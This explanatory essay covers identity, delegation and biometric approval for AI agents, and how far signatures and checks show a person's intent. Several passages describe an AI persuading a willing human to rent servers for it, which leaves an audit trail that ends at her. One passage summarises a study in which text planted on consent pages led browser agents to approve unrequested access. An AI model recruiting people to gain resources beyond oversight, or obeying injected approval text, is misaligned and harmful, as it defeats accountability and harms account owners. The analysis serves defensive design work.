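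Giving each agent a smaller limit does not cap their combined spending. If Ruth's agent gives €20 a month to each of two booking agents, each stays under Ruth's €30 limit, but together they can spend €40. Blackburn and colleagues address this with a ledger that reserves money before each payment. In their example, Jane, a finance director, lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When two $4,000 payments come in at once with only $5,000 left for the month, the ledger reserves money for one and refuses the other.

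This works because all of the agent's payments go through one ledger. If Ruth's two booking agents shopped at companies that share no records, no single company would see that together they had gone over her limit. Jane avoids the problem by forbidding her agent to pass on its authority, which is probably the right choice until agents have a common way to track their combined spending.

### Telling one agent from another

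A chain of grants is useful only if services can tell which agent they are dealing with. Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a person, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it a thousand times.

South and colleagues build on proposals for AI identifiers by their co-author Alan Chan and others. Chan and his colleagues worry about attackers who alter an agent's ID on its way to a service, who invent an ID and claim that it comes from a well-known AI company, or who put a genuine ID on an agent of their own. They propose a digital signature that covers both the ID and the agent's output, much as a website's certificate protects the pages it sends. An attacker who copied the ID could not then attach it to different output. But even a harmless change, such as correcting the agent's spelling, would break the signature.

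Agents also need to check each other. For example, an impostor could pose as a hospital, send a claim to an insurer's agent, and collect the money. In the design by South and colleagues, the two agents exchange tokens, and each asks the OpenID provider that issued the other's tokens to check them. If the agents use different providers, the providers have to cooperate.

Ramil and colleagues go further and ask what makes an agent the same agent from one day to the next. Their scheme uses four kinds of evidence:

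- a fingerprint of the software, including a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does)
- a record of its behaviour, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses a request
- a cryptographic identifier derived from the agent's own public key
- its human owner and what that owner has delegated to it

The key identifies a specific agent as long as nobody steals it, whereas every copy of the same model has the same hash of its weights. But the key does not reveal which model is running, and outsiders cannot check the hash because owners keep the weights private, so an owner could register one model and run another.

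This is why the scheme includes behaviour. Suppose the trading agent normally responds in around 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the platform allows responses to vary by three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. If the agent starts taking 280 milliseconds, the platform warns Alice that someone may have swapped the model. Ramil and colleagues accept that a careful attacker could stay within the limits on every measure, and that a slow network could set off a false alarm.

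Rathbun would have been a difficult case. The agent changed models repeatedly, and the file describing its personality included an instruction to update that file as it learned who it was. Its account name, some files and the person who could turn it off stayed the same. If the operator had registered the agent, each change of model would have required a new fingerprint or set off an alarm, and either would have shown that the software had changed. But an agent whose software never changes may still be working for someone other than its registered owner, and none of the four kinds of evidence would show this.

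### Vouching for an agent without giving a name

The three-token design requires Ruth to identify herself to an OpenID provider, which could track her agent across services. South and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for her, or using credentials she can present without involving a provider each time.

Adler and colleagues point to a more private option, in which a personhood credential shows that a real person stands behind the agent without revealing who. Ruth's phone could make the same zero-knowledge proof as when she opens an account herself and include the agent's public key in what it proves. The hosting company would receive her service-specific pseudonym and a key that identifies the agent. It could tell that one real person had vouched for the agent and whether that person had vouched for others.

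The company cannot sue a pseudonym, but it can suspend Ruth's. Every agent she has vouched for would then lose access, and she could not get back in by registering a new agent with the same credential. But other services would not learn of the suspension, because she has a different pseudonym on each, and she might hold a second credential from another issuer. Losing access will deter a spammer who needs the service every day more than it will deter someone who needs it once.

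In Rathbun's case, GitHub could have barred the operator as well as the agent without learning the operator's name. Shambaugh would still not have known who the operator was, and the post would already have been online.

World released a toolkit of this kind, called AgentKit, in March 2026. It lets a person with a World ID vouch for agents, which can then prove to a website that a unique human has vouched for them. The website can then count people instead of agents, so if it offers one free trial per person, someone with fifty agents gets only one. The proof does not show that the person is supervising the agents, or that they are doing what she wants.

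### When silence becomes informative

Rathbun's operator wanted to stay hidden and presumably would not have voluntarily attached a credential to the agent. Adler and colleagues argue that voluntary credentials can still expose such agents indirectly, because once most honest people disclose that they stand behind their agents, an agent without a credential looks more suspicious.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website each day, of which 100 are abusive and never disclose anything.

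| Harmless agents that carry a credential | Agents without one | Share of those that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 720 of 900 | 280 | 36% |
| 855 of 900 | 145 | 69% |

At 10%, the website would lose too many good visitors if it turned away every agent without a credential, but at 69% it might well turn them away, or at least restrict them. The remaining honest operators then have a strong reason to get credentials, which makes agents without them even more suspicious. This can happen without a law requiring disclosure.

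The argument is sound within its limits, but the system harms honest people who cannot get a credential, including people without documents and those with good reason to distrust every available issuer. Their agents look the same as abusive ones from the outside, and they are treated worse as the system works better for everyone else.

It also assumes that abusive operators cannot get credentials. If 50 of the 100 abusive agents in the last row had credentials, about 5.5% of the agents with credentials would be abusive, and the website would be less alert to them than before. An agent that Dana vouches for would be in this group, because she has a valid credential and is willing to use it.

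### Standards in late 2026

Many components of these designs are established standards. OAuth and OpenID Connect are widely used on the web, and the World Wide Web Consortium adopted version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials format in May 2025. There is less agreement on how to combine these standards for AI agents.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a review of the problem in October 2025, with South as lead author. It concluded that existing standards work reasonably well for an agent that stays within one organisation's systems, but not for agents that cross between organisations or bring in other agents.

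The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a relevant standard in 2020. It lets a service exchange one OAuth token for another that names both a subject and an actor who acts on the subject's behalf. If Ruth's agent used her password, its actions would look like hers, but this token shows that the agent is acting for her. The token can also list earlier actors in a chain. However, under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as background information. The standard alone therefore does not provide the check on every link that Ruth's booking agent needs. People have since submitted drafts to the IETF that extend OAuth for AI agents, but anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing until the IETF adopts it.

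In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents and asked for comments on a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to them.

Companies and researchers keep proposing their own formats. Ramil and colleagues say developers could build their scheme from existing open-source parts. Blackburn and colleagues use their own names for nearly every record, and they note that existing payment networks do not generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so each network needs an adapter. Until services agree on a format, a person may sign a clear delegation that the service her agent visits cannot read.

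### Which way the record points

Suppose the AI that Dana trusts also asks her for an agent that can rent servers without her approval each time. Dana registers the agent and signs a delegation that allows it to spend up to €100 a month for a year. She enters "run a personal server" as the agent's goal on the form. The agent later passes part of the job to a booking agent.

All the signatures are valid, and each link grants less authority than the one before. The record shows that Dana authorised an agent, which authorised a booking agent. But the AI had first decided to get servers and asked Dana to sign. The record begins with her signature and omits the conversation that led to it.

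The designers intended authority to pass from human to agent. Blackburn and colleagues state the principle most plainly, calling an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it". South and colleagues define the delegation token as something a human signs to let an AI act for her. Ramil and colleagues put humans and AI agents in two separate classes, and their ownership relation always pairs a human owner with an agent. They argue that this separation prevents people from using human credentials to launch swarms of bots for which nobody is accountable. But their scheme sorts identifiers, and Dana's belongs to a human, so she would pass.

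A grant of authority must begin with a person such as Ruth, who has a bank account and a legal identity and whom a court can hold to an agreement. An AI has none of these, so a grant that began with one would be useless to the hosting company. Blackburn and colleagues list collusion and malicious conduct by people who satisfy all the formal rules among the risks their system does not eliminate.

Adding a way to record that a person acts for an AI would not solve the problem. The IETF's format does not prevent someone from naming an AI as the subject and Dana as the actor, but a service would read such a token to mean that Dana was using the AI's rights. The right to rent a server was her own, and the signatures cannot prove why she used it. South and colleagues' token has room for a summary of the agent's goal, and ChainIT's record of each grant includes a permitted purpose, but either could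 only reflect what Dana chose to declare.

A standard question might still help, such as whether anyone asked Dana to set up the agent and whether that party was an AI. Dana is not ashamed of helping and might answer truthfully, unless the AI had asked her not to. But as DiResta noted, no protocol yet exists for declaring this kind of relationship. If something goes wrong with one of the servers, the hosting company can trace the signatures from the booking agent to Dana's agent and then to Dana, but no further.

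## What a signed approval shows about the approver's intention

An agent can ask a person to approve a specific action instead of relying on a broad delegation. Before it pays a bill or deletes a folder, it sends a request to a person's phone, and she confirms with a fingerprint. The service then has a fresh, signed approval from a human for that one action.

Suppose Ruth's agent finds a backup service for her photographs and asks her to approve a payment of €120 to company A. She confirms on her phone, and company A receives the signed approval. The company could draw any of these conclusions from it, each stronger than the one before:

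1. Someone touched Ruth's phone.
2. The person who touched it was Ruth.
3. The phone displayed "€120 to company A", and Ruth signed exactly that.
4. Ruth understood what she was agreeing to.
5. Ruth wanted it for reasons of her own.

Engineers can supply good evidence that Ruth herself signed a particular payment. It is much harder to establish whether she understood the payment and why she wanted it, because no device measures either.

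### A touch and a fingerprint

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, describes both the user's touch and the check on who is touching. A passkey is a private key that a device uses to log its owner in without a password. When Ruth logs in, the website sends her phone a random number called a challenge. The phone signs the challenge along with the website's address and some yes-or-no flags. Because the signature covers the address and the challenge, a thief who copied it could not use it on another site or for a later login.

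One flag shows *user presence*. The phone sets it when someone interacts with the phone, usually by touching it. The standard requires nothing more, so Ruth's son could trigger the flag.

Another flag shows *user verification*, meaning that the phone has checked a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint. It tells the website that the same user has come back, but not who Ruth is. W3C warns that "the same user" may be several people if they know the same PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints on one device. Gervais points out in *What proof of human presence must mean* that the flag also doesn't reveal which method the phone used, so the website can't tell from the flag whether Ruth used her fingerprint or her sister typed in the PIN.

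An attacker might fool a fingerprint or face match by replaying a recording or feeding a fake image straight into the software. *Liveness detection* looks for signs that a living person supplied the sample at that moment, but that person may not have meant to supply it. According to NIST guidelines that Gervais cites, a phone's front camera can capture a face during ordinary use, so NIST also requires a deliberate act, such as tapping a button. That act shows that Ruth meant to log in, but not that she meant to approve a payment.

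W3C requires much more for consent, which it defines to include "reading and understanding prompts", and it makes the device responsible for ensuring that nothing happens without it. However, the flags that reach the website cover only presence and verification, and Ruth's phone cannot detect whether she read anything.

### Signing the exact payment

A login signature covers a random challenge, so it wouldn't show whether the payer approved €120 or €1,200. Article 5 of the EU's rules on strong customer authentication closes this gap for remote electronic payments. As Gervais summarises it, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code.

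One way to tie an approval to a specific payment is to hash the payment details and have the phone sign the hash. Blackburn and colleagues include the payer, payee, amount, currency, fees and period of validity, among other details. If Ruth's agent later changed €120 to €1,200, the hash would be different and her signed approval would no longer match.

In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an order for replacement machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the AI agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. She is still at her desk, so a system that checked only her face would let the new order through. He argues that any material change should cancel the approval, and that an approval should expire quickly even if nothing changes.

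A signature covers data, but Ruth approves what she sees on a screen. A dishonest app could show her €12 and ask her phone to sign €120. Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft W3C standard, addresses this problem by having the browser display the payment details and the bank check the signed details against the payment it expects. This can catch a merchant who gives one amount to the bank and another to the browser. It makes it much safer to conclude that Ruth saw the right amount, provided that her browser is honest, which the bank cannot learn from the signature alone.

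### Mandates for agents that shop

Payment companies are now extending this approach to agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called *mandates*. One shows the shop what the agent may buy, and another shows the payment companies what it may pay.

In the current version of AP2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Ruth signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without any language model. The shop signs the contents of the basket, and the final mandate contains a hash of that signed basket, so neither the agent nor the shop can change the contents undetected. Mastercard maintains a compatible draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which it developed with Google. Both companies have contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, as a starting point for common standards.

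Both specifications distinguish between a user who is present to approve the purchase and one who has left the agent to complete it alone.

| | Ruth is present | Ruth is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth sees and signs | The exact basket and payment | Limits, such as a maximum price and a list of approved shops |
| Who signs the final purchase | Ruth | Her agent, with a key that Ruth's mandate names |
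| What the shop checks | That Ruth signed this basket | That Ruth signed the limits and that the basket is within them |
| How long Ruth's signature is valid in Mastercard's draft | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |

A mandate is good evidence that Ruth saw and signed the exact purchase if she was present for it. If she was absent, it is equally good evidence of the limits she signed, but she never saw the purchase itself. A mandate signed in advance is a delegation credential for shopping, with the usual weakness that software can enforce some wishes better than others.

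AP2's designers write that the limits let a verifier check whether a purchase matches "the User's intent", but the verifier can check only whether it matches the limits the user wrote down. In Mastercard's draft, software enforces the amount and the payee, while the brand, colour and size are for information only. One of the draft's examples is a request for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. If an agent bought a child's racket there for $299, the purchase would meet both limits, and only a customer who had also listed acceptable products would be protected.

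Payment engineers use "intent" to mean what the customer told the agent to buy, and a signed mandate is a reasonable record of that. In ordinary speech, intent also includes what the customer is trying to achieve by buying it, which the mandate does not record. An earlier overview of AP2 called the customer's signature on a basket "non-repudiable proof of their intent", which is defensible only in the engineers' sense.

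### Fingerprints for agents' actions

Security companies spent much of 2026 selling similar approvals for agents inside businesses. In June, Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI* reported that the company Token was offering "hard gates", which stop an agent from sending money, deleting data or changing access rights until an authorised person approves the action on a biometric device. Token's chief executive, Kevin Surace, said that using one AI to watch another is probabilistic, whereas "biometric assured identity is deterministic".

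Other products attach the approval to a specific action. According to Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation*, iProov checks for a live face and links the result to one action, using an open protocol it released in September. Another identity company, Proof, has a system called x401. The agent shows the user the proposed action, she approves it with a biometric, and a key in protected hardware signs a record linking her verified identity to the terms. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that x401 now works inside ChatGPT, and that a third company, Hypr, sends sensitive requests to a human supervisor who approves them with a passkey.

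These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, but the mechanisms are sound and they solve a real problem. An agent that goes wrong overnight cannot supply its supervisor's face. Surace's claim holds at most for identity, and even there a biometric match has an error rate. It doesn't extend to the supervisor's judgement, which a fingerprint scan doesn't make any less fallible. Marketing and press coverage often blur this distinction. Biometric Update's *Agentic authorization emerges as biometrics’ next killer use case*, for instance, describes a need to connect an agent's authorisation to "the live presence and intention of a real person", as if one scan could capture both. iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, is right that "agents will never have faces", but an agent can ask a person to approve its request with a face scan.

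### An agent that follows the wrong instructions

A person may fully understand what she signs and still find her agent working for somebody else. Norm Hardy described the general problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to save some optional output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

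The customer did not need to steal a password or forge anything, because the operating system checked whether the compiler had permission but not whose request it was carrying out. Hardy proposed that a customer who named a file also pass along his own permission to write to it. The compiler would then use the customer's permission to write the customer's output and its own to write the statistics.

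That remedy depends on the program keeping the two requests apart, and language models are bad at this. Ruth's instructions and the text of a web page reach her agent as a single sequence of text, which is why prompt injection works.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether text planted on a consent page, where a user grants an application access to an account, could lead a browser agent to approve access that its task had never mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in 10 of 10 runs, gpt-5.4 in 4 of 10, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 3 of 3. These samples are small, and newer models may resist better, but the differences between the models suggest that a service cannot assume much about the agent using it.

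The experimenters also tried a consent page that asked the reader to review the details before approving, and Claude approved just as often. A separate gate, which worked from a declaration of what the task needed, stopped all 30 attacks it faced and let every authorised approval through. The gate can only be as good as the declaration, and the same limit applies to the scope of a delegation token.

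On an ordinary consent page, the click on "approve" may not come from a person. This is a good reason for AP2's rule that no language model may control the screen on which the user signs. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the signed limits to cap the damage. If Ruth lets her agent spend up to €300 on a storage drive at three approved shops, a planted sentence in a product description cannot make it spend €3,000. It could still make the agent choose an overpriced drive for €299, and every signature on that purchase would be valid.

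### People who approve without reading

People also approve things carelessly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Comparing each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, it found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

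This fits the idea that people stop looking closely once approval becomes routine, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed ordinary work and did not assign anyone to conditions. The agents' code may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which kinds of change were safe. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by examining 108 people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, since an improvement in one agent's code should not raise approval of another's. An experiment that planted the same errors early and late would give stronger evidence.

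People's own accounts are clearer. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents how they handled permission prompts. Only 3 said they read them carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The group was small and recruited from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the exact proportions mean little. The same participants then did nine tasks with a new system that limited each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary interface gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool in question. Such limits make an unread approval less dangerous, which may be a more realistic goal than getting people to read the prompts.

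Users sometimes fail to review an agent's actions because the prompts are too frequent or uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt might accurately show a short command that runs a script, but the user would have to open the script to learn what she was allowing. Her signature would be evidence that she saw the command, but almost no evidence that she knew its effect.

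Some arrangements require even less of the approver. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw an agent as it worked through eight tasks on websites with manipulative designs. Letting the playback continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. This rule is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that adopted it would record an approval from someone who had walked away from the screen.

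Approving requests without reading them can also mislead systems that learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of preference. In that case, a tool that uses past approvals to predict what a user wants would give the agent more freedom because that user was tired or under pressure.

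Asking for more approvals therefore does not always make a system safer. Gervais notes that NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and approve, because people approve without comparing. He would reserve fresh confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, that send money or data outside an organisation, or that widen the agent's own permissions. Tsipursky suggests quietly altering a material term in a simulated request and measuring how many employees notice. This test would show a company how reliable its approvals are on average, but not whether Ruth read a particular request.

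### What a signature leaves out

Ruth's phone calculates her signature from two inputs:

σ = Sign(k, m)

The signature is computed from *k*, Ruth's private key, and *m*, the content, which here is the payment of €120 to company A and the phone's flags. Her reasons are not an input, so everything the company can check would be the same if her reasons were different.

Ruth might have signed because she wanted the backups, because she mistook the request for her electricity bill, or because she wanted to get back to her film. Her approval would pass the same checks in each case.

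A service could learn more about whether an approver understood a purchase by asking her to type the amount herself or say in her own words what she was buying. A correct answer would be some evidence that she had read the screen, though the extra step would annoy people who had already read it. But her agent could have told her what to type, and the answer would not show why she wanted the purchase.

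Researchers have to ask people separately whether they wanted what they approved. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent proposed 18 actions to each participant, 7 of which went beyond its task. At the end, participants reviewed the actions that had been carried out and marked each one "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." The last two options would make little sense if permitting an action always meant wanting it. This method works because study participants have little reason to lie, but a company selling servers cannot count on honest answers.

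A signature is still some evidence of what the signer wants. People rarely approve spending €120 of their own money on something they do not want, so company A would usually be right to assume that Ruth wanted her backups. But the company bases that assumption on what it knows about customers and money, and cryptography adds nothing to it. The evidence is much weaker when an approval costs the signer nothing, or when she has already approved forty other requests that afternoon.

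### When attributable consent is enough

The designers of these protocols could fairly reply that they never aimed to prove what an approver privately intended. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how online shops can carry these records, describes them as stored evidence of the user's consent. In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates with signed receipts to show what the user saw and what each company did. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is also developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

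On this view, courts have long managed without knowing anyone's private reasons. Contract law generally holds adults to what they sign even if they did not read it, with exceptions such as fraud and duress. If people could escape a contract by saying they had not meant it, nobody could rely on a signature.

This is a good reply when the dispute is about who bears a loss and money can make up for it. If Ruth says she never bought the backups, her mandate and the receipt largely settle the matter. Company A doesn't need to know whether she wanted them for her photographs or to please her brother. Much of commerce is like this, and a bank that demanded to know its customers' motives would be intrusive and slow.

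Ruth's intention is less clear when she was absent and her agent bought something she would have refused. The mandate shows that the purchase was within her limits, which favours the shop, but it does not settle whether she or the agent's maker should bear the loss. AP2 and Mastercard's draft both leave dispute resolution to others. At a panel described in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that consumers' current protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules, and that the industry's protocols will need regulation behind them. The law of delegation could help, but lawyers developed it for estate agents and other human representatives. A signature could also lead people to blame the nearest human for a choice she barely made.

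Attributable consent is not enough when the signer's reasons matter to other people. A bank may need to know only that a customer agreed to pay for a server, since the customer would lose the money. But the people whom the server might be used to harm never agreed to anything, and refunding the customer would not help them. They would want to know the server's purpose before it was switched on. Even if Dana approved the payment in person, after reading every word on a screen that displayed it accurately, the signed record would not show that purpose.

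## Why a check cannot tell a willing helper from a person acting for herself

The hosting company could check customers like Dana more thoroughly. Besides the proof from her credential, it could ask for a face scan, question her on a video call and time her replies. The *transcript* is everything the company receives during a check, including messages, signatures, sensor readings and their timing. A longer transcript makes it harder for software posing as a person, or a thief with a stolen phone, to pass the check. But Dana is who she appears to be, and the company wants to know whether she is acting for herself.

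### Same inputs, same transcript

Suppose a customer has just passed. The company is weighing two possibilities: she is a cooperating human (C), or she is acting for herself (S). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, describes how the transcript T should affect its view:

P(C | T) / P(S | T) = [P(T | C) / P(T | S)] × [P(C) / P(S)]

The bar means "given", so P(T | C) is the probability of this transcript if the customer is a cooperating human. The company starts with the odds on the far right and ends with the odds on the left. The check affects the result only through the fraction in the middle, called the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 10 would multiply the odds that she is a helper by ten, and a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged.

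What the company receives depends on its own challenges, which it picks without knowing what kind of customer it has, and on what the customer brings to the check:

T = f(challenges, key, device, body, answers)

Her purpose is not one of the check's inputs, but it could still affect them, for example if people who help an AI answered questions differently. If purpose affects none of the inputs, helpers have the same mix of keys, phones, faces and answers as everyone else, and every possible transcript is exactly as probable whether she is helping an AI or acting for herself. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the check should not change the company's belief about whom she is acting for.

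A cleverer analysis of the transcript cannot get around this. If the company trains a program to flag helpers, it will flag them at the same rate as people acting for themselves, because both groups produce each transcript with the same probability. A program tuned to catch 90% of helpers will also flag 90% of the people who want a server for themselves.

This argument applies only to distinguishing a willing helper from a person acting for herself. A valid proof is still overwhelming evidence that the company is not dealing with software that lacks access to a credential, because such software would almost never produce a valid proof.

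### One customer in ten thousand

Suppose the company has a million human customers and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are cooperating humans. (The figure is invented, since nobody has counted.) It runs a check that 98% of real people pass, while the rest fail because of bad lighting or a forgotten PIN. Later it notices that some customers never log in to their servers again after setting them up. Suppose this is true of half of the cooperating humans, who rented the server for something else to use, and 1% of other customers. A helper is then 50 times as likely as another customer to never log in again.

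| | Cooperating humans | People acting for themselves | Share who are cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Passed the check | 98 | 979,902 | 0.01% |
| Passed, and never logged in again | 49 | 9,799 | 0.5% |

The check removes 2% of both helpers and ordinary customers, so helpers still make up 1 in 10,000 of those who remain. Among accounts with the missing logins, their share is about fifty times higher, but closing all those accounts would still shut out about 200 ordinary customers for each helper.

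If the clues were independent, a second clue of the same strength would raise the figure to 20%, and a third to 93%. But clues like these usually overlap. A customer who never logs in will probably never ring support or change a setting either, whatever her reasons, so the three signs together are little more evidence than one.

The starting figure may also depend on the check. Before a service requires credentials, an AI can open an account itself. Afterwards it needs a person, which gives it a reason to look for somebody like Dana.

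### Where the argument can give way

Real cases may not meet the conditions of the argument, and when one fails, the company has something to work with.

A company may be able to detect a helper who has been threatened or deceived. It could give every customer a second PIN that seems to work normally but raises an alarm. Someone acting under threat may want to use it, and hardly anyone else would, so its use would be strong evidence of a threat. A helper whom the AI has deceived has nothing to hide, and may repeat what the AI told her if the company asks why she wants the account. Neither method would catch Dana, because she wants the plan to succeed.

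The company could ask whom the server is for, since a helper might answer differently from other people. Suppose 30 of the 100 cooperating humans say that it is for an AI, and that 1 in 1,000 ordinary customers gives the same answer by mistake or as a joke. About 3% of the customers who give that answer are then helpers, which is 300 times the starting share of 0.01%. Among the customers who say "for me", the share falls to 0.007%, so the 70 helpers who gave that answer look slightly less suspicious than before. (Whether the company could penalise a false answer is a matter of accountability.) A customer's order can also be a clue. If helpers tended to rent unusually large servers, a large order would raise suspicion, but it would do the same for everybody who needs a large server for their own business.

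The argument also assumes that Dana can talk to the AI in private. If the AI runs on its developer's computers, the developer may have a record of the request, and a conversation in which the AI asks for a server and Dana agrees would be nearly conclusive evidence that she was helping it. But someone would have to search many other people's conversations to find it, and the developer would have to be willing to share it. An AI that runs on a privately owned machine may leave no record with any company, and one that switches between companies' models, as Rathbun did, leaves only part of the record with each.

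Finally, the company may know more than the transcript shows. It can watch how customers use its servers, as in the example above, and look at who pays for them. It could learn far more by combining its records with those of other services. Personhood credentials are designed so that services can't use them to do this, because the combined records would also expose everyone who rents a server for private reasons. Protecting Ruth's privacy therefore protects Dana's to some extent.

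### In the same room

The strongest check a company could plausibly run is a supervised one. Dana comes to its office, puts her phone in a locker, shows her passport, and signs on the company's own device while a clerk watches. This rules out faked faces and stand-ins, and nobody can dictate her replies. It also takes her an afternoon, which limits how many visits one helper can make.

But the AI asked her last week, and she remembers why she came. The clerk sees a real woman with a genuine passport who signs her own name, and he would see the same if Ruth had come. The extra sensors measure only her body, so they can't show whom she is acting for.

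The clerk could also interview Dana and try to judge whether she is honest, but people are bad at this. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that observers correctly identified 47% of lies but also took 39% of true statements for lies. A judgment that Dana is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise the company's belief from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. Even this small gain depends on Dana lying, which she has no need to do if the clerk never asks whom the server is for.

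### Relays and willing provers

Cryptographers and identity engineers have studied related problems, mostly ones in which the person being checked and the person holding the key are different people. Andrieu was considering this situation when he argued that no remote check works if the user is complicit, because whoever receives a challenge can pass it to an accomplice who answers in real time. He concluded that a verifier can be certain only in a shared physical space, where it can observe the person with its own sensors. The best remote substitute he offered was a credential obtained in person within the last few days, though he said the "complicit conspirator problem" would remain.

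He cited a 2019 paper by Rachel Arnold and Dave Longley, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Do Not Solve the Privacy-Trust Problem of Attribute-Based Credentials*, whose argument is narrower than his claim. In one of its examples, a dishonest Alice offers to prove things on Bob's behalf. If Bob is too young to buy something, he can forward the shop's request to Alice and give the shop her proof that she is over 18. Arnold and Longley present this as a weakness of credentials that use zero-knowledge proofs and say a verifier could detect the deception with other kinds.

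Hardman's *trust paradox rebuttal* disputes the second part. He was working on zero-knowledge credentials at the time, and tells readers to be as sceptical of him as of his opponents. In his counterexample, Alice has an ordinary digital driving licence without zero-knowledge features. Bob forwards her the shop's request, which includes a random number to prevent reuse. Alice reveals every field on her licence, adds the number, signs the result and sends it to Bob, who passes it on. The shop correctly verifies that the signature is genuine and that Alice is over 18, but Bob gets the privileges that her proof grants.

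Hardman is right that this works with any credential, so Andrieu's broad claim is correct. The paper Andrieu cited argues for something more limited, but Hardman accepted the broader claim in his reply to Andrieu. A draft ISO/IEC standard on privacy and zero-knowledge proofs now covers the problem in a section on the "Alice and Bob collusion attack".

Arnold and Longley also argued that Alice would behave if the shop could trace the proof to her and she risked legal trouble. Hardman responds with the example of college students who buy alcohol for their roommates. The student in the shop is of age, shows her own identity card and carries out the bottles, so nobody relays anything. She is the closest everyday equivalent of Dana. Hardman notes that even if the shop matched the buyer's biometrics, buying for somebody else would still be easy and only buying in bulk would become hard.

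The idea of a relay is older than digital credentials. In the *chess grandmaster problem*, usually credited to the mathematician John Conway, a beginner plays two grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other. She copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are really playing each other, and she is certain to win one game or draw both. Either grandmaster could reasonably conclude that a grandmaster had chosen the moves he received, but not that the person he was playing had chosen them.

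In 1987 the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt and two colleagues showed that the same trick works against identification protocols, including ones that reveal nothing about the secret key. In *mafia fraud*, the key's owner helps without knowing it. For example, while she pays for lunch in a restaurant that criminals own, their accomplice at a jeweller's forwards the jeweller's challenges to the restaurant's terminal, so she pays for his diamonds. In *terrorist fraud*, the owner helps on purpose, for example by answering a border checkpoint's challenges so that someone else can cross under her name.

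Cryptographers later found a defence called *distance bounding*, in which the verifier times the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whoever computed it is nearby. By Hardman's figures for an ordinary connection, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Special hardware can narrow this to a few metres, which is enough to catch the accomplice at the jeweller's.

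The defence is weaker against a willing owner, who might give her accomplice the key, though designers have tried to discourage this. It has nothing to measure in Dana's case, because she is holding the phone that contains her key and renting the server under her own pseudonym. Only a request passed between her and the AI, days before the company sent its challenge.

### People who spoke a chatbot's words

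Even in the same room, it can be hard to tell whose words a person is speaking. In *A truly human interface* (2015), the psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie ran three studies using speech shadowing, in which a person repeats words from another source almost as fast as they arrive. Their speaker sat face to face with a participant and repeated a chatbot's words. They called this combination of a human body and a program's words an *echoborg*.

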